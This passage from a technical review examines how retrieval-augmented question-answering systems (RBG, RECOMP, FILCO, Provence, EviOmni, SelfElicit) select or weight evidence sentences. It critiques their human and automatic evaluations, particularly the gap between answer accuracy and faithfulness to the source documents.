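| Full RBG against FiD | Correctness | 62% | 4% | 34% | 0.47 |
| Full RBG against FiD | Fluency | 26% | 12% | 62% | 0.65 |

RBG's strongest result by far is the 62% to 4% preference for the full system over FiD on correctness. But FiD lacks both the reader and the pre-training, and the pre-training alone won on correctness by 47% to 23%, a slightly wider margin than the reader's. An ordinary FiD generator could get the benefit of pre-training without sentence scores.

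The margins may not be directly comparable either. The percentages for the full system are all even, as they would be if each of the 50 questions counted once, by majority vote. The other two comparisons include odd percentages, which suggests that they count individual judgments. Majority voting tends to widen a lead that most annotators share.

The choice of questions probably favoured RBG. Su and colleagues drew ten questions from each of five levels of overlap between documents and reference answers. Only 21% of MS MARCO test questions have an overlap above 0.6, so this sample is likely to over-represent high-overlap questions, on which RBG does best.

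### What Fleiss' kappa measures

Fleiss' kappa shows how far a group of annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Its formula is

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P is the average share of annotator pairs who gave the same verdict on the same question, and P_e is the share expected if verdicts fell at random in their overall proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

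For the reader's effect on correctness, the overall proportions were 45%, 25% and 30%, so

P_e = 0.45² + 0.25² + 0.30² ≈ 0.36

A kappa of 0.06 then means that two annotators agreed on which answer was more correct about 39% of the time, barely more than the 36% expected by chance. For relevance, they agreed 49% of the time, compared with 42% by chance, and for fluency 73%, compared with 40%.

Annotators often agree poorly on long answers, but not always. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024), medical annotators also had low agreement in some batches, mostly because one chose a winner where another chose a tie. If the same happened with RBG, the low kappa makes opposite preferences look more common than they were. The annotators for *LFQA-E* could also choose a tie, but they reached about 0.65 on a similar agreement measure for two raters. They had an expert-checked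 reference answer for each question, compared the responses with it one piece of information at a time, and spent around seven minutes on each pair.

### A small real gain or a spill-over

The preference for the reader could be real even though kappa is near zero. Kappa measures whether annotators agree on particular questions, while the 45% and 25% are shares of all judgments. Of the 150 judgments, about 67 favored the version with the reader and 38 favored the version without it. If the annotators had guessed, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But this calculation treats the judgments as independent, and 15 people made all of them, so a few people's habits could have strongly affected the result.

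If the preference is not due to chance, the reader may have made the answers slightly more accurate. Many small corrections, each of which only some annotators noticed, would produce a clear overall preference with little agreement on individual questions. A few obvious corrections would produce more agreement. For example, if the reader had removed an obvious error from ten of the 50 answers, all three annotators had noticed every time, and the remaining preferences had split evenly, kappa would be about 0.18 with the same overall shares. The observed kappa of 0.06 is lower, but with 50 questions the difference could be due to chance.

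The other explanation is that an annotator who finds an answer more relevant or easier to read may also rate it as more correct, without having found any difference in its facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) observed this directly in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They showed crowd workers some responses that a model had written for a different request. These responses were off topic but no more likely to contain false statements, and the instructions told the workers to judge facts in absolute terms. The workers still marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. In another experiment, the workers overlooked more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, judged against the researchers' own careful annotations. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) warns of a related bias, in which people find statements more truthful when they are easy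 to process.

RBG's annotators were not crowd workers, and they were told to look facts up. But most questions were outside their field, and like the computer science students who struggled to judge answers for Krishna and colleagues, such annotators tend to rely on features that are easy to see. Xu and colleagues analysed 50 written justifications from domain experts and 50 from crowd workers. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. The crowd workers were far more likely to base their choice on conciseness or specific detail.

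If another quality influenced the annotators' correctness ratings, it was more likely relevance than fluency. The annotators agreed well on fluency, so if fluency had driven their correctness ratings, they should have agreed on those too. They disagreed about relevance almost as much as about correctness, so each annotator's impression of relevance could have influenced their correctness rating. The reader's lead is also twice as large for relevance (40 percentage points) as for correctness (20 points).

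The pre-training shows the opposite pattern, with a lead of 24 points on correctness but only 13 on relevance and 3 on fluency, so a spill-over is a less likely explanation there. On this evidence, the reader mainly makes answers more relevant, as the fixed copy distribution would suggest, and the pre-training is more likely than the reader to make them more accurate. Individual ratings would show whether the same annotators preferred an answer for both relevance and correctness, but Su and colleagues did not publish them.

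### Factual correctness instead of faithfulness

The stated aim in Su's thesis is answers that are "faithful to facts in the source documents". The annotators checked statements against Wikipedia, other web pages and the reference answer. They may have opened some of the retrieved documents, which come from Wikipedia, but the procedure did not require it. The ratings could therefore improve while the answers became less faithful, so they don't test the claim of faithfulness, even if all the annotators agreed on which answers were correct.

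Su and colleagues don't explain the choice, but the work involved may have been one reason. Each question comes with ten documents of up to 300 word pieces, so a careful annotator would have to search as many as 3,000 word pieces for every statement. Chen and colleagues later had annotators make 12,000 such judgments on 4,000 answer sentences, marking each sentence as supported, partly supported or unsupported by the documents the generator had received. Automatic entailment models did much better than chance on the same task, but their accuracy was 15% below human agreement. *Verify with Caution* (2025) concludes that such checkers are not yet reliable for some uses without further adjustment.

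The annotators also missed errors. Su and colleagues illustrate the scoring with two pairs of answers, and the better answer in each pair has the top score for both relevance and correctness. One of these better answers lists weight gain first among the symptoms of hyperthyroidism, which typically causes weight loss. The other calls the municipality of Cabo de Hornos "the capital of the province of Puerto Williams", although Puerto Williams is a town in that municipality and is itself the provincial capital. However, the weaker answer about hyperthyroidism got the lowest score for relevance and the highest for correctness, so at least one annotator could distinguish the two.

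### Short-answer recall

Su and colleagues also tried to estimate faithfulness automatically. They took systems trained on MS MARCO, had them write long answers to questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and counted how often the long answer contained the known short answer.

| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| BART, no documents | 10.44% | 9.13% |
| BART with retrieved documents | 16.37% | 11.57% |
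| FiD | 43.93% | 22.94% |
| RBG | 43.93% | 23.36% |

RBG and FiD get the same score on Natural Questions, and RBG leads by 0.42 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Su and colleagues take the HotpotQA result as a sign that RBG gives faithful answers to complex questions. But the lead is tiny, and the test should have favoured RBG because its reader had trained on both datasets, with short answers of this kind as the target. If the reader's guidance helped the generator pick out the right fact, the benefit should have been easiest to see here.

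Recall is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. It checks for one string and ignores every other statement in the answer. A system can also produce that string from memory, as BART does in about a tenth of cases without documents. Recall also misses some correct answers. For a HotpotQA question about which French ace pilot flew *L'Oiseau Blanc*, the listed answer is "Charles Eugène", the pilot's first names. RBG's answer names the same man as Charles Nungesser, which doesn't match the string.

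### The Dow Jones answer

Su and colleagues illustrate the reader's effect with two examples, one of which is a question about "ABC" liquor stores. The version without the reader gave a general description of liquor stores, while the version with it gave the more relevant answer "Alcoholic Beverages Control".

The other example, on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, is meant to show a gain in faithfulness. Without the reader, the system called the Dow an index of "30 major U.S. stock indexes" and said it was last updated on May 26, 1896, the date the retrieved text gives for its first calculation. With the reader, the system made neither error, but it called the Dow "the oldest and most famous of the Dow averages", although one of the documents describes it as the second-oldest US market index, after the Dow Jones Transportation Average.

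Su and colleagues suspect that the reader gave one sentence a high score and so weakened the others in the same document. A better score might not have helped, because a higher score for the sentence with "second-oldest" makes both "second" and "oldest" more likely, and whether the two words stay together depends on the generator.

### Controls that are missing

None of the ablations changes the reader's scores while leaving the rest of RBG as it is. Experiments of that kind would show whether it matters which sentences get the high scores. For the bridge question, the scores might look like this:

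| Sentence | Reader | Uniform | Shuffled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers designed the bridge in 1923 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| The bridge opened in 1932 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Crowds lined the road | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| The toll ended in 1950 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0 |

- Uniform scores keep the copy distribution and the switch but remove the guidance. If a system trained with them did as well as RBG, the benefit would come from copying.
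- Shuffled scores are as uneven as the reader's but usually favour the wrong sentences. If they did no harm, the generator would not be depending on the reader's choice. Some work from 2026 includes a comparable test with random highlights.
- Oracle scores go only to sentences that people have marked as evidence, such as the supporting facts in HotpotQA. They show how much a perfect reader could add. If even they did not help, there would be no point in improving the reader.
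- A check of each claim against the retrieved documents, for every version, would measure faithfulness itself. The other controls need it too, since with ROUGE-L alone they would only show what raises overlap.

Yu and colleagues came closest to the oracle test, though they supplied evidence as extra text instead of scores. They picked sentences from the retrieved passages that shared words with the reference answer, and gave them to a BART-based FiD generator as one more passage. ROUGE-L rose from 30.0 to 30.7 on ELI5 and from 44.3 to 46.9 on ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions with answers that people wrote from Wikipedia passages. The ELI5 gain is about as large as RBG's 0.76 over FiD, even though RBG never sees the reference answer at test time. This is a further reason to doubt that choosing better sentences explains RBG's gain, but the two studies used different ROUGE packages and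 numbers of documents.

A bare list of the words shared with the reference answer raised ROUGE-L much more, to 36.7 on ELI5 and 52.7 on ASQA, but it did not make the answers reliable. Asked who plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, the system with the word list called it a 2009 film directed by Heath Ledger. The film came out in 1999, and Ledger acted in it. That answer scored 48.6 on ROUGE-L. The answer based on whole sentences scored 28.8, but Yu and colleagues judged that it contained fewer hallucinations.

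They also mixed wrong words into the lists for ASQA to imitate an imperfect reader. The lists had to reach an F1 of about 74 before the answers scored higher than those without any evidence. The model had trained on perfect lists, which probably made it rely on them too much, but RBG's frozen reader also showed that poor guidance can be worse than none.

### Later work on RBG

RBG appears to have no published replication. Su's thesis reports the same results three months later, without new controls. Xu and colleagues, who call the state of evaluation in the field "dire", cite RBG but don't test it. Yu and colleagues quote its scores without rerunning it.

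Du, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *Evidence-Enhanced Triplet Generation Framework for Hallucination Alleviation in Generative Question Answering*, object that methods like RBG require the extra effort of building a separate model to extract evidence. They train the generator itself to produce the evidence, along with two related tasks. On MultiRC, a dataset of questions that require several sentences from one document, this raised exact match from 57.2 to 61.9 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Without the evidence task, the score was 60.8. Their baselines include three other methods for reducing hallucination, but not RBG.

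The evidence about RBG is therefore still limited to what its designers published in 2022. Anyone running the missing controls would first have to rebuild the system from an incomplete description.

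## 2023 to 2026: deleting low-scoring sentences instead of weighting them

Yu and colleagues built ideal evidence from the reference answers and also used it to test deletion. In some versions, the generator received only the question and the evidence, without the retrieved passages. The evidence took the form of whole sentences, lists of words, or short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. The table gives ROUGE-L on ASQA, where FiD scored 44.3 with the top three passages and no evidence.

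| Evidence | FiD, evidence only | FiD, evidence and passages | Mixture of experts, evidence and passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 46.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
| Short statements | 47.7 | 49.7 | 50.4 |
| Words | 50.0 | 52.7 | 55.7 |

The evidence sentences alone scored 2.3 points higher than the three full passages, and adding the passages back raised the score by only 0.3. Some of the 2.3-point gain probably comes from better retrieval, because Yu and colleagues took the evidence from a larger set of passages than the three the generator received. On ELI5, the top 20 passages contain 38.1% of the answer's words, compared with 13.7% for the top three.

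The last column shows how much the choice of generator matters. The mixture of experts encodes four inputs: the question alone, the question with the evidence, the question with the passages, and everything together. It predicts the next word from each and averages the predictions, giving more weight to inputs whose encoding resembles the question's. With the same text as FiD, it scored 1.0 point higher for sentences and 3.0 higher for words. On ELI5 it did no better than FiD, and the passages changed FiD's scores by at most 0.1.

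One question was about the car in *To Catch a Thief*. In the first passage, Grace Kelly drives a metallic blue 1953 Sunbeam Alpine, and the word list included "Sunbeam" and "Alpine". FiD wrote about James Bond's vehicles and a stolen Holden Monaro from another film. The mixture named the right car but gave it a V8 engine, which belongs to the Holden in the passages. Yu and colleagues measured only ROUGE-L, not faithfulness.

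### The case for deletion

If the generator had received only the sentence about Grace Kelly's car, it could not have taken the V8 engine from the passage about the Holden. Weighting and marking leave the other passages in the input, so the generator can still take a wrong detail from them.

Deletion also works with any generator because it only shortens the input text, whereas RBG can't pass its scores to a commercial model that accepts only text. Shorter texts take less computation to process. In tests reported in *Provence* (Chirkova, Formal and colleagues, 2025), removing 49% of the retrieved text made generators of 7 to 13 billion parameters about twice as fast when they processed 256 questions at a time, and 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast with one question at a time.

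The drawback of deletion is that the generator cannot recover a sentence the reader wrongly drops. Suppose the reader gives "The bridge opened in 1932" a low score. The generator can still use the sentence if it is only given less weight, but if it is deleted, the only year left for the bridge may be 1923, when engineers designed it. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran et al. (2024) found the same problem when filtering whole passages. Their filter stopped irrelevant passages from lowering accuracy but also removed relevant ones. They proposed training the generator on a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages instead, and found that 1,000 examples were enough to make it robust to the irrelevant ones.

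In earlier work by Baumel and colleagues, the deletion baseline did little better than ignoring the query. No matched test compared deletion with marking until 2026. Even so, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) treats extraction and pruning as a regular step between ranking the passages and writing the answer.

### RECOMP and FILCO: labels from the correct answer

A deleting reader needs training labels that show which sentences are useful. *RECOMP* (Xu, Shi and Choi, 2023) gave a fixed language model each training question with one candidate sentence at a time, and labelled as useful the sentence that best led the model to the correct answer. The reader turns the question and each sentence into separate vectors. It learns to place the useful sentence close to the question and up to five similar but less useful ones further away. At test time it keeps the closest sentence,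 or the closest two for HotpotQA.

The table shows results on Natural Questions with a 20-billion-parameter generator. Tokens are words or word pieces. The last column combines two figures that Xu, Shi and Choi report separately, one for questions where the text contains the correct answer and one for questions where it doesn't.

| Text given to the generator | Tokens | EM | Text contains the correct answer | Text contains the generated answer |
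|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five full documents | 660 | 39.4 | 57% | 90% |
| Reader's choice of sentence | 37 | 36.6 | 28% | 49% |
| Ideal sentence | 34 | 60.2 | 34% | 42% |
| Random sentence | 32 | 23.3 | – | – |
| None | 0 | 22.0 | – | – |

A random sentence was hardly better than none, so the reader's choice of sentence mattered, which the RBG experiments had not shown. The reader kept about 6% of the text, which lowered the score by 2.8 points.

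But a sentence can help the generator answer correctly without being evidence for the answer. The ideal sentence led to a correct answer for 60.2% of questions but contained that answer for only 34%, so for at least a quarter of the questions, the generator answered correctly from a sentence that didn't state the answer. With 20 candidates per question, one may lead the generator to the right answer by chance or by prompting it to recall something from training. A reader trained on such labels learns to pick sentences that produce correct answers, whether or not they support those answers.

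When the text lacked the correct answer, the generator copied a wrong one from it in 81% of cases with full documents and 33% with the selected sentence. Xu, Shi and Choi count this as an improvement, but the share of all answers that appeared in the text given to the generator also fell, from about 90% to 49%. Part of that drop occurs because a longer text is more likely to contain an answer by chance. But it also suggests that the shorter input made the generator rely more on memory, which is the opposite of faithfulness. Xu, Shi and Choi did not check whether the text supported the answers. For a second compressor, which writes a summary instead of selecting sentences, they judged 67% to 83% of the summaries fully supported by the documents, depending on the dataset.

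Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three ways to label the useful sentence for their method, FILCO:

- the first sentence that contains the correct answer;
- the sentence that shares the most words with the answer or, in fact verification, with the claim;
- the sentence t that most increases the generator's probability of the correct output o for question q, measured by the ratio p(o | t, q) / p(o | q).

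The best label depended on the task. With FLAN-T5 as the generator, the three labels led to exact match scores of 44.7, 30.0 and 39.9 on Natural Questions, and accuracies of 80.9%, 86.4% and 95.8% on the fact verification dataset FEVER. One FEVER claim says that the horse was domesticated around 2000 BCE. Word overlap picks a sentence about chariot burials from about 2000 BCE, while the probability ratio picks the one that dates domestication to about 3500 BCE.

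A language model trained on these labels then writes out the sentence to keep, shortening the generator's input by 44% to 64%. With five passages, exact match on Natural Questions rose from 47.6 to 61.8. F1 on a short-answer version of ELI5 rose from 72.7 to 73.9. Wang and colleagues present FILCO as a remedy for hallucination, but they measured only accuracy and word overlap.

### Provence: one model that ranks and prunes

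RECOMP's sentence selector keeps a fixed number of sentences even if the passage is useless or every sentence matters. Provence, the pruner by Chirkova and colleagues, can keep any number, including none. It builds on a reranker, a model many systems already use to reorder passages after the first search. The reranker takes the question and one passage together as input and scores the passage's relevance. Provence adds a second output, the probability that each token belongs in the pruned text. One run of the model produces both outputs, so a system that already uses a reranker can prune passages with almost no extra computation.

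The labels come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a larger language model. It receives a question and a passage with numbered sentences, and must answer from the passage alone and cite the sentences it uses. Tokens in cited sentences get the label "keep" and all others get "drop". If the model outputs "No answer", the whole passage gets "drop". Chirkova and colleagues discard cases with neither a citation nor "No answer". Asking the model to list anything relevant gave worse results than asking it to answer and cite.

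The training data are 370,000 MS MARCO questions, each with five retrieved passages of one to ten sentences. For one passage, training minimises

L = −Σ_k log P(y_k) + λ·(s − z)²

where y_k is the correct label of token k, s is the original reranker's score for the passage and z is Provence's score. The second term, with λ set to 0.05, keeps the model from losing its ability to rank passages. It worked, since Provence ranked passages about as well as the original reranker on every test collection.

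Turning token probabilities into sentence decisions takes two steps. Provence first marks every token whose probability exceeds a threshold T, then keeps each sentence in which more than half of the tokens are marked. With made-up probabilities, two sentences from the bridge example would fare like this:

| Sentence | Probability for each word | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.70, 0.55, 0.90 | Keep (5 of 5) | Keep (4 of 5) |
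| Engineers designed the bridge in 1923 | 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.30, 0.15, 0.20 | Keep (4 of 6) | Drop (0 of 6) |

The tokens of a sentence tend to have similar probabilities because they all had the same label in training. Unlike RBG's scores, these probabilities don't have to add up to one across sentences, so Provence can drop all of a useless passage except the page title, which Chirkova and colleagues always keep.

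### Why it helps to score sentences together

Suppose a passage reads "Work on the bridge took nine years. It opened in 1932." A reader that scores each sentence separately processes "It opened in 1932" without the context needed to determine whether "it" is a bridge, a hotel or a railway line. A model that encodes the whole passage can connect "it" to "the bridge" through attention, so the vectors for the second sentence carry information from the first. *XProvence* (Mohamed, Elhoseiny and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why joint scoring allows more precise pruning.

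If the reader keeps only "It opened in 1932", the generator lacks the sentence that identifies "it", just as a reader scoring that sentence alone would. A joint reader can learn to keep both sentences, but only if the labelling model cites both. The page title often helps identify "it" as well.

In a small test of this, Chirkova and colleagues wrote five questions with answers and inserted the answers at random positions in 100 Wikipedia passages. In one version, each answer spanned two sentences, such as "Experiments were conducted using a library. Its name is Bergen." Provence usually kept both sentences and dropped the rest, but did worse when the answer came at the very start or end of a passage, where the training data had few examples.

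Provence was also compared with DSLR, which applies a reranker to one sentence at a time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, Provence scored 56.0 after removing 82.4% of the text, while DSLR scored 50.7 after removing 83.4%. DSLR did about as well as Provence on news questions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of scoring sentences together, because DSLR's reranker was also not trained on which sentences to drop.

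### Full text against pruned text

In the main test, Llama-2-7B-chat answered questions using five passages. Chirkova and colleagues chose this fairly weak generator because it depends more on its documents. Another language model judged the answers against short reference answers.

| Dataset | Full text | Pruned, T = 0.1 | Removed | Pruned, T = 0.5 | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllabus QA (course information) | 52.9 | 49.8 | 60.6% | 51.0 | 76.5% |
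| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 80.7 | 80.6 | 49.0% | 80.3 | 67.4% |
| RGB (news) | 93.5 | 94.4 | 60.5% | 96.3 | 69.3% |

On BioASQ, half of the text could be deleted without any real loss. RGB has only about 200 questions, so its gain at the lower threshold is about two answers. Scores on Syllabus QA fell by 3.1 points at the lower threshold but only 1.9 at the higher one, which keeps a subset of the same sentences. Either the extra sentences did harm or differences of about a point are noise.

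The loss on Syllabus QA is larger than it looks. A RECOMP summariser that removed 98.9% of the text still scored 38.1, only about 15 points below the full text, and pruning lost a fifth of that difference. A generator can't answer questions about a particular course's deadlines from its training, but it may be able to answer many biomedical questions that way, so stable accuracy on BioASQ could partly come from answers that didn't depend on the passages.

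*EnComp* (2026), which introduced a competing pruner, also compared methods on questions about research papers. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, Provence had the highest F1 of seven methods, at 22.5, while RECOMP's sentence selector scored 16.5. These scores also measure only overlap with reference answers.

None of these scores shows whether the passages support the answers, and deletion makes this harder to check because an answer can be faithful to the pruned text but contradict the original document. In one of Chirkova and colleagues' examples, the question is what the Tower of London was originally used for. Provence kept a sentence saying that the monarch used the Tower, "as a royal castle", to imprison people, but dropped the one that calls holding prisoners "originally an incidental role of the Tower". A generator could still answer "a royal castle", but it could also answer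 "a prison", and a check against the pruned text might well accept that.

### Pruning in other languages

XProvence applies the same method to a reranker that supports more than 100 languages. Mohamed and colleagues compared three kinds of training data: the original English data, machine translations of it into 16 languages, and labels for Wikipedia passages originally written in those languages. Training on English alone worked about as well as the alternatives or better, which suggests that most of what a pruner learns does not depend on the language. They still used the translated data for their final model.

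On two sets of questions answered from Wikipedia, MKQA and TyDiQA, XProvence removed 40% to 60% of the text with no drop in score. It also worked for eight languages missing from its training data, including German, Hebrew and Vietnamese, and for non-English questions with English passages. It could remove less text for medical and shopping questions, which came with passages already chosen to contain the answer. It beat DSLR on everything except the shopping questions.

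Mohamed and colleagues did not measure faithfulness in any language. They scored MKQA and TyDiQA answers by the share of the reference answer's three-character sequences that appear in the generated answer, so an answer can add any number of unsupported statements without losing points. They measured accuracy on the medical test and used a language model to judge the shopping answers.

### An extractor trained by reinforcement learning

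A reader that scores a sentence in one pass may drop a clue that matters only together with another. In *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore have a language model reason about the passages before it extracts anything. To test the idea, they first trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 620 examples, one with the reasoning and one without. When the passages contained the correct answer, the extracted text kept it in 75.2% of cases with reasoning and 70.8% without. On HotpotQA, the figures were 67.7% and 60.6%.

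The full method, EviOmni, uses reinforcement learning. For each question the model writes several responses, each with reasoning, evidence and an answer, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward is

R = 0.8·R_answer + 0.1·R_length + 0.1·R_format

R_answer is the average F1 of three answers to the same question. The model writes one from the passages and its reasoning, one from the evidence alone, and one from everything. For the evidence-only answer, the system deletes the passages and reasoning and processes the remaining text from scratch, because the model's internal vectors could otherwise still carry information from the deleted text. R_length is higher when the reasoning is longer than the evidence and when the evidence is much shorter than the passages. The score for the second comparison reaches its maximum once the evidence is at least 90% shorter. R_format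 is 1 if the response has the required structure and 0 if not.

Training subtracts the average reward for the same question from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation. If two responses earn 0.49 and 0.51, their values become −1 and +1, even though the rewards barely differ. Zhao and colleagues never divide by less than 0.1, so the values in this example are only −0.1 and +0.1.

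The table gives exact match scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained only on Natural Questions. The "reasoning prompt" column gives scores for a model without this training that reasoned about the passages and wrote out the relevant information.

| Dataset | Full passages | RECOMP | FILCO | Reasoning prompt | EviOmni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 42.0 | 37.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 | 41.1 |
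| TriviaQA | 57.0 | 56.6 | 54.1 | 54.3 | 56.8 |
| HotpotQA | 19.2 | 18.5 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| 2WikiQA | 32.4 | – | 27.5 | 37.2 | 38.8 |
| MuSiQue | 11.8 | – | 8.4 | 16.0 | 18.0 |

FILCO, which had raised exact match on Natural Questions in its designers' test, lowered it here by more than five points. EviOmni did nearly as well as the full passages on the first two datasets and better on the other three, whose questions require several facts. But the generator that received full passages had no reasoning step, and the reasoning prompt alone accounts for most of the gain on 2WikiQA and MuSiQue, so the benefit there seems to come more from reasoning about the passages than from deleting text.

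Zhao and colleagues varied the answer reward but report no ablation of the length or format reward. The choice of answer reward made little difference. Rewarding only the answer from the evidence gave an average exact match of 39.13 over the first three datasets, and rewarding all three answers gave 39.48. On TriviaQA, the evidence-only reward was better, at 57.38 against 56.84.

They also added the 7-billion-parameter extractor to Search-R1, a system that searches repeatedly while answering a question. Average exact match over five datasets rose from 36.3 to 37.4 with a 7-billion-parameter search model and from 39.7 to 39.9 with a 32-billion-parameter one. The retrieved text shrank to about a ninth of its original size.

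All of these results concern answer accuracy, and the reward doesn't encourage faithfulness either. EviOmni writes its evidence freely instead of selecting sentences, and no part of the reward compares that evidence with the passages. If the model writes "The bridge opened in 1932" from memory, it gets the same reward as if it had found the sentence in a document. On Natural Questions, the smaller model's evidence is about 13 words long, 38 times shorter than the five 100-word passages, which leaves little room for anything but the answer.

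*CLaRa* (2025), which compresses documents into vectors instead of deleting sentences, provides one of the few measurements of faithfulness under compression. Faithfulness, as judged by a language model, fell as compression increased. Deleting sentences could have the same effect, but accuracy scores would not reveal it. *EffComp* (2026), which trains a compressor partly by reinforcement learning, still counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer.

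## 2025: using the generator's own attention to find and mark evidence

RBG, RECOMP and Provence all depend on a reader trained to find evidence. *SelfElicit* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, first published in February 2025) instead takes sentence scores from the generator's own attention and requires no training. It runs the generator once to see which sentences it attends to, tags those sentences in the prompt, and runs the generator again to get the answer.

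### From attention to tags

SelfElicit works with decoder-only models. The prompt contains the instructions, then the documents, then the question. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, and each head computes its own attention weights over all the tokens so far. The method has six steps:

1. Give the model the plain prompt and let it generate one token.
2. In each layer, average the attention weights over all the heads.
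3. For each sentence, average these weights over its tokens.
4. Average the result over the deeper half of the layers.
5. Select every sentence that scores at least half as much as the highest-scoring one.
6. Put a text marker before and after each selected sentence, tell the model that the markers show important evidence, and generate the answer from the new prompt.

Steps 2 to 5 correspond to the formulas

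a_j^ℓ = (1/H)·Σ_h a_j^(ℓ,h)

ā_i^ℓ = (1/n_i)·Σ_j a_j^ℓ

e_i = (1/|L|)·Σ_ℓ ā_i^ℓ

select sentence i if e_i ≥ α·max(e)

where a_j^(ℓ,h) is the attention to token j from head h in layer ℓ, H is the number of heads, n_i is the number of tokens in sentence i, L is the deeper half of the layers, and α is 0.5.

For the bridge question, the scores might be 0.010 for the opening, 0.004 for the design, 0.002 for the crowds and 0.001 for the toll. The threshold is half the highest score, or 0.005, so only "The bridge opened in 1932" gets tags. The highest-scoring sentence always passes, so SelfElicit, like RBG's reader, can't indicate that the documents contain no evidence.

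Averaging over tokens keeps long sentences from scoring higher just because they are long, but it can also give a long sentence a low score when only one of its words is important. Suppose "1932" gets 0.04 of the attention and each of the other four words in its sentence gets 0.0025, which gives the average of 0.010. If the sentence had 24 other words instead of four, each still getting 0.0025, its average would be 0.004. The threshold would then drop to 0.002, and the sentences about the design and the crowds would be tagged too.

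### Finding evidence without using it

Liu and colleagues compared the attention per token in evidence sentences with the average for the whole context. In the deeper layers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, evidence sentences received far more attention than the rest, even when the models answered incorrectly. The models often seemed to locate the evidence but fail to use it.

One of their examples asks which South Australian city has the suburb that the cricketer Walter Giffen came from. One sentence in the context says that Giffen was born in Norwood, and another says that Norwood is a suburb of Adelaide. The model answered "Norwood" without tags and "Adelaide" when the evidence was tagged.

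Liu and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the scores identify evidence. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen evidence sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen non-evidence sentence. Random scores give 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 91.2 | 85.4 | 88.2 |
| NewsQA | 92.7 | 88.7 | 91.5 |
| Natural Questions | 90.9 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
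| TriviaQA | 73.3 | 68.9 | 70.6 |

The HotpotQA figures are the most reliable because they use the supporting facts that annotators marked. For the other datasets, any sentence containing a correct answer counted as evidence, whether or not it supported that answer. Liu and colleagues attribute the low TriviaQA figures to questions with several accepted answers, where the model may focus on the evidence for just one.

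These results weaken the case for a separate reader, since a generator that can already rank evidence this well may not need one. But Liu and colleagues deliberately left out methods trained for a particular task or dataset, so they did not show that attention does better than a trained reader.

Later work supports the distinction between locating and using evidence, but is less favourable to SelfElicit's way of reading attention. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers built from language models, which choose among fixed answers without writing text. It tested several ways of finding evidence on 3,279 questions with human annotations. The paper's own method, which learns a weight for each attention head, ranked human-marked evidence well even when the classifier chose the wrong answer. It did this better than leave-one-out scoring, which removes one sentence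 at a time and measures how much the probability of the model's answer drops.

Leave-one-out and attention measure different things. If a model wrongly answers "1923" to the bridge question, removing the sentence about the design will probably lower the probability of that answer most, so leave-one-out points to that sentence, while attention may still point to the sentence about the opening. In one test, Cheng and colleagues asked a model whether a proposed answer to a question about a financial report was correct, and varied the proposed answer. Wrong or meaningless proposed answers made leave-one-out much worse at finding the evidence but hardly affected Jevidence. Attention-based methods in general were less sensitive to these changes. Attention therefore seems better at showing what is relevant to the question than what determined the answer.

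Cheng and colleagues also found that earlier attention-based methods, including an adapted SelfElicit, recovered the human-marked evidence poorly in these classifiers. One possible reason is that SelfElicit weights all attention heads equally, although they serve different functions. It also uses attention only from the end of the prompt. Jevidence adds the positions just before the end, and this addition accounted for most of its advantage over a similar trained method. In Gemma 4, a newer model, most layers can attend only to the preceding 1,024 tokens, so Cheng and colleagues used only the layers that can attend to the whole input.

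Tags may help a model that already attends to the evidence by increasing that attention. Liu and colleagues found that sentences received more attention per token after they were tagged. Tagging therefore has a similar effect to adding scores to attention, as QFS-BART did, but works through the text of the prompt. The order of the prompt may also matter. A decoder-only model processes each token using only the text before it, so if the documents come before the question, the first run processes them without the question. On the second run, the tags mark which sentences matter for the question while the model is still processing the documents.

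### Results for six models

Liu and colleagues tested SelfElicit on the validation sets of four datasets, which contain 4,212 to 12,836 questions each. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results on HotpotQA and the average time per question across all four datasets.

| Prompt | EM | F1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.9 | 57.7 | 224 ms |
| With an instruction to think step by step | 60.4 | 58.6 | 225 ms |
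| Everything tagged | 60.7 | 59.0 | 226 ms |
| Model asked to pick out the evidence, which is then tagged | 66.3 | 66.3 | 1,672 ms |
| SelfElicit | 68.5 | 69.5 | 264 ms |

Tagging everything is a useful control because it adds the same markers and the same claim that the context contains important evidence. It raised exact match by only 1.8 points, compared with 9.6 for SelfElicit. Asking the model to copy out the evidence came close to SelfElicit's score but took more than six times as long.

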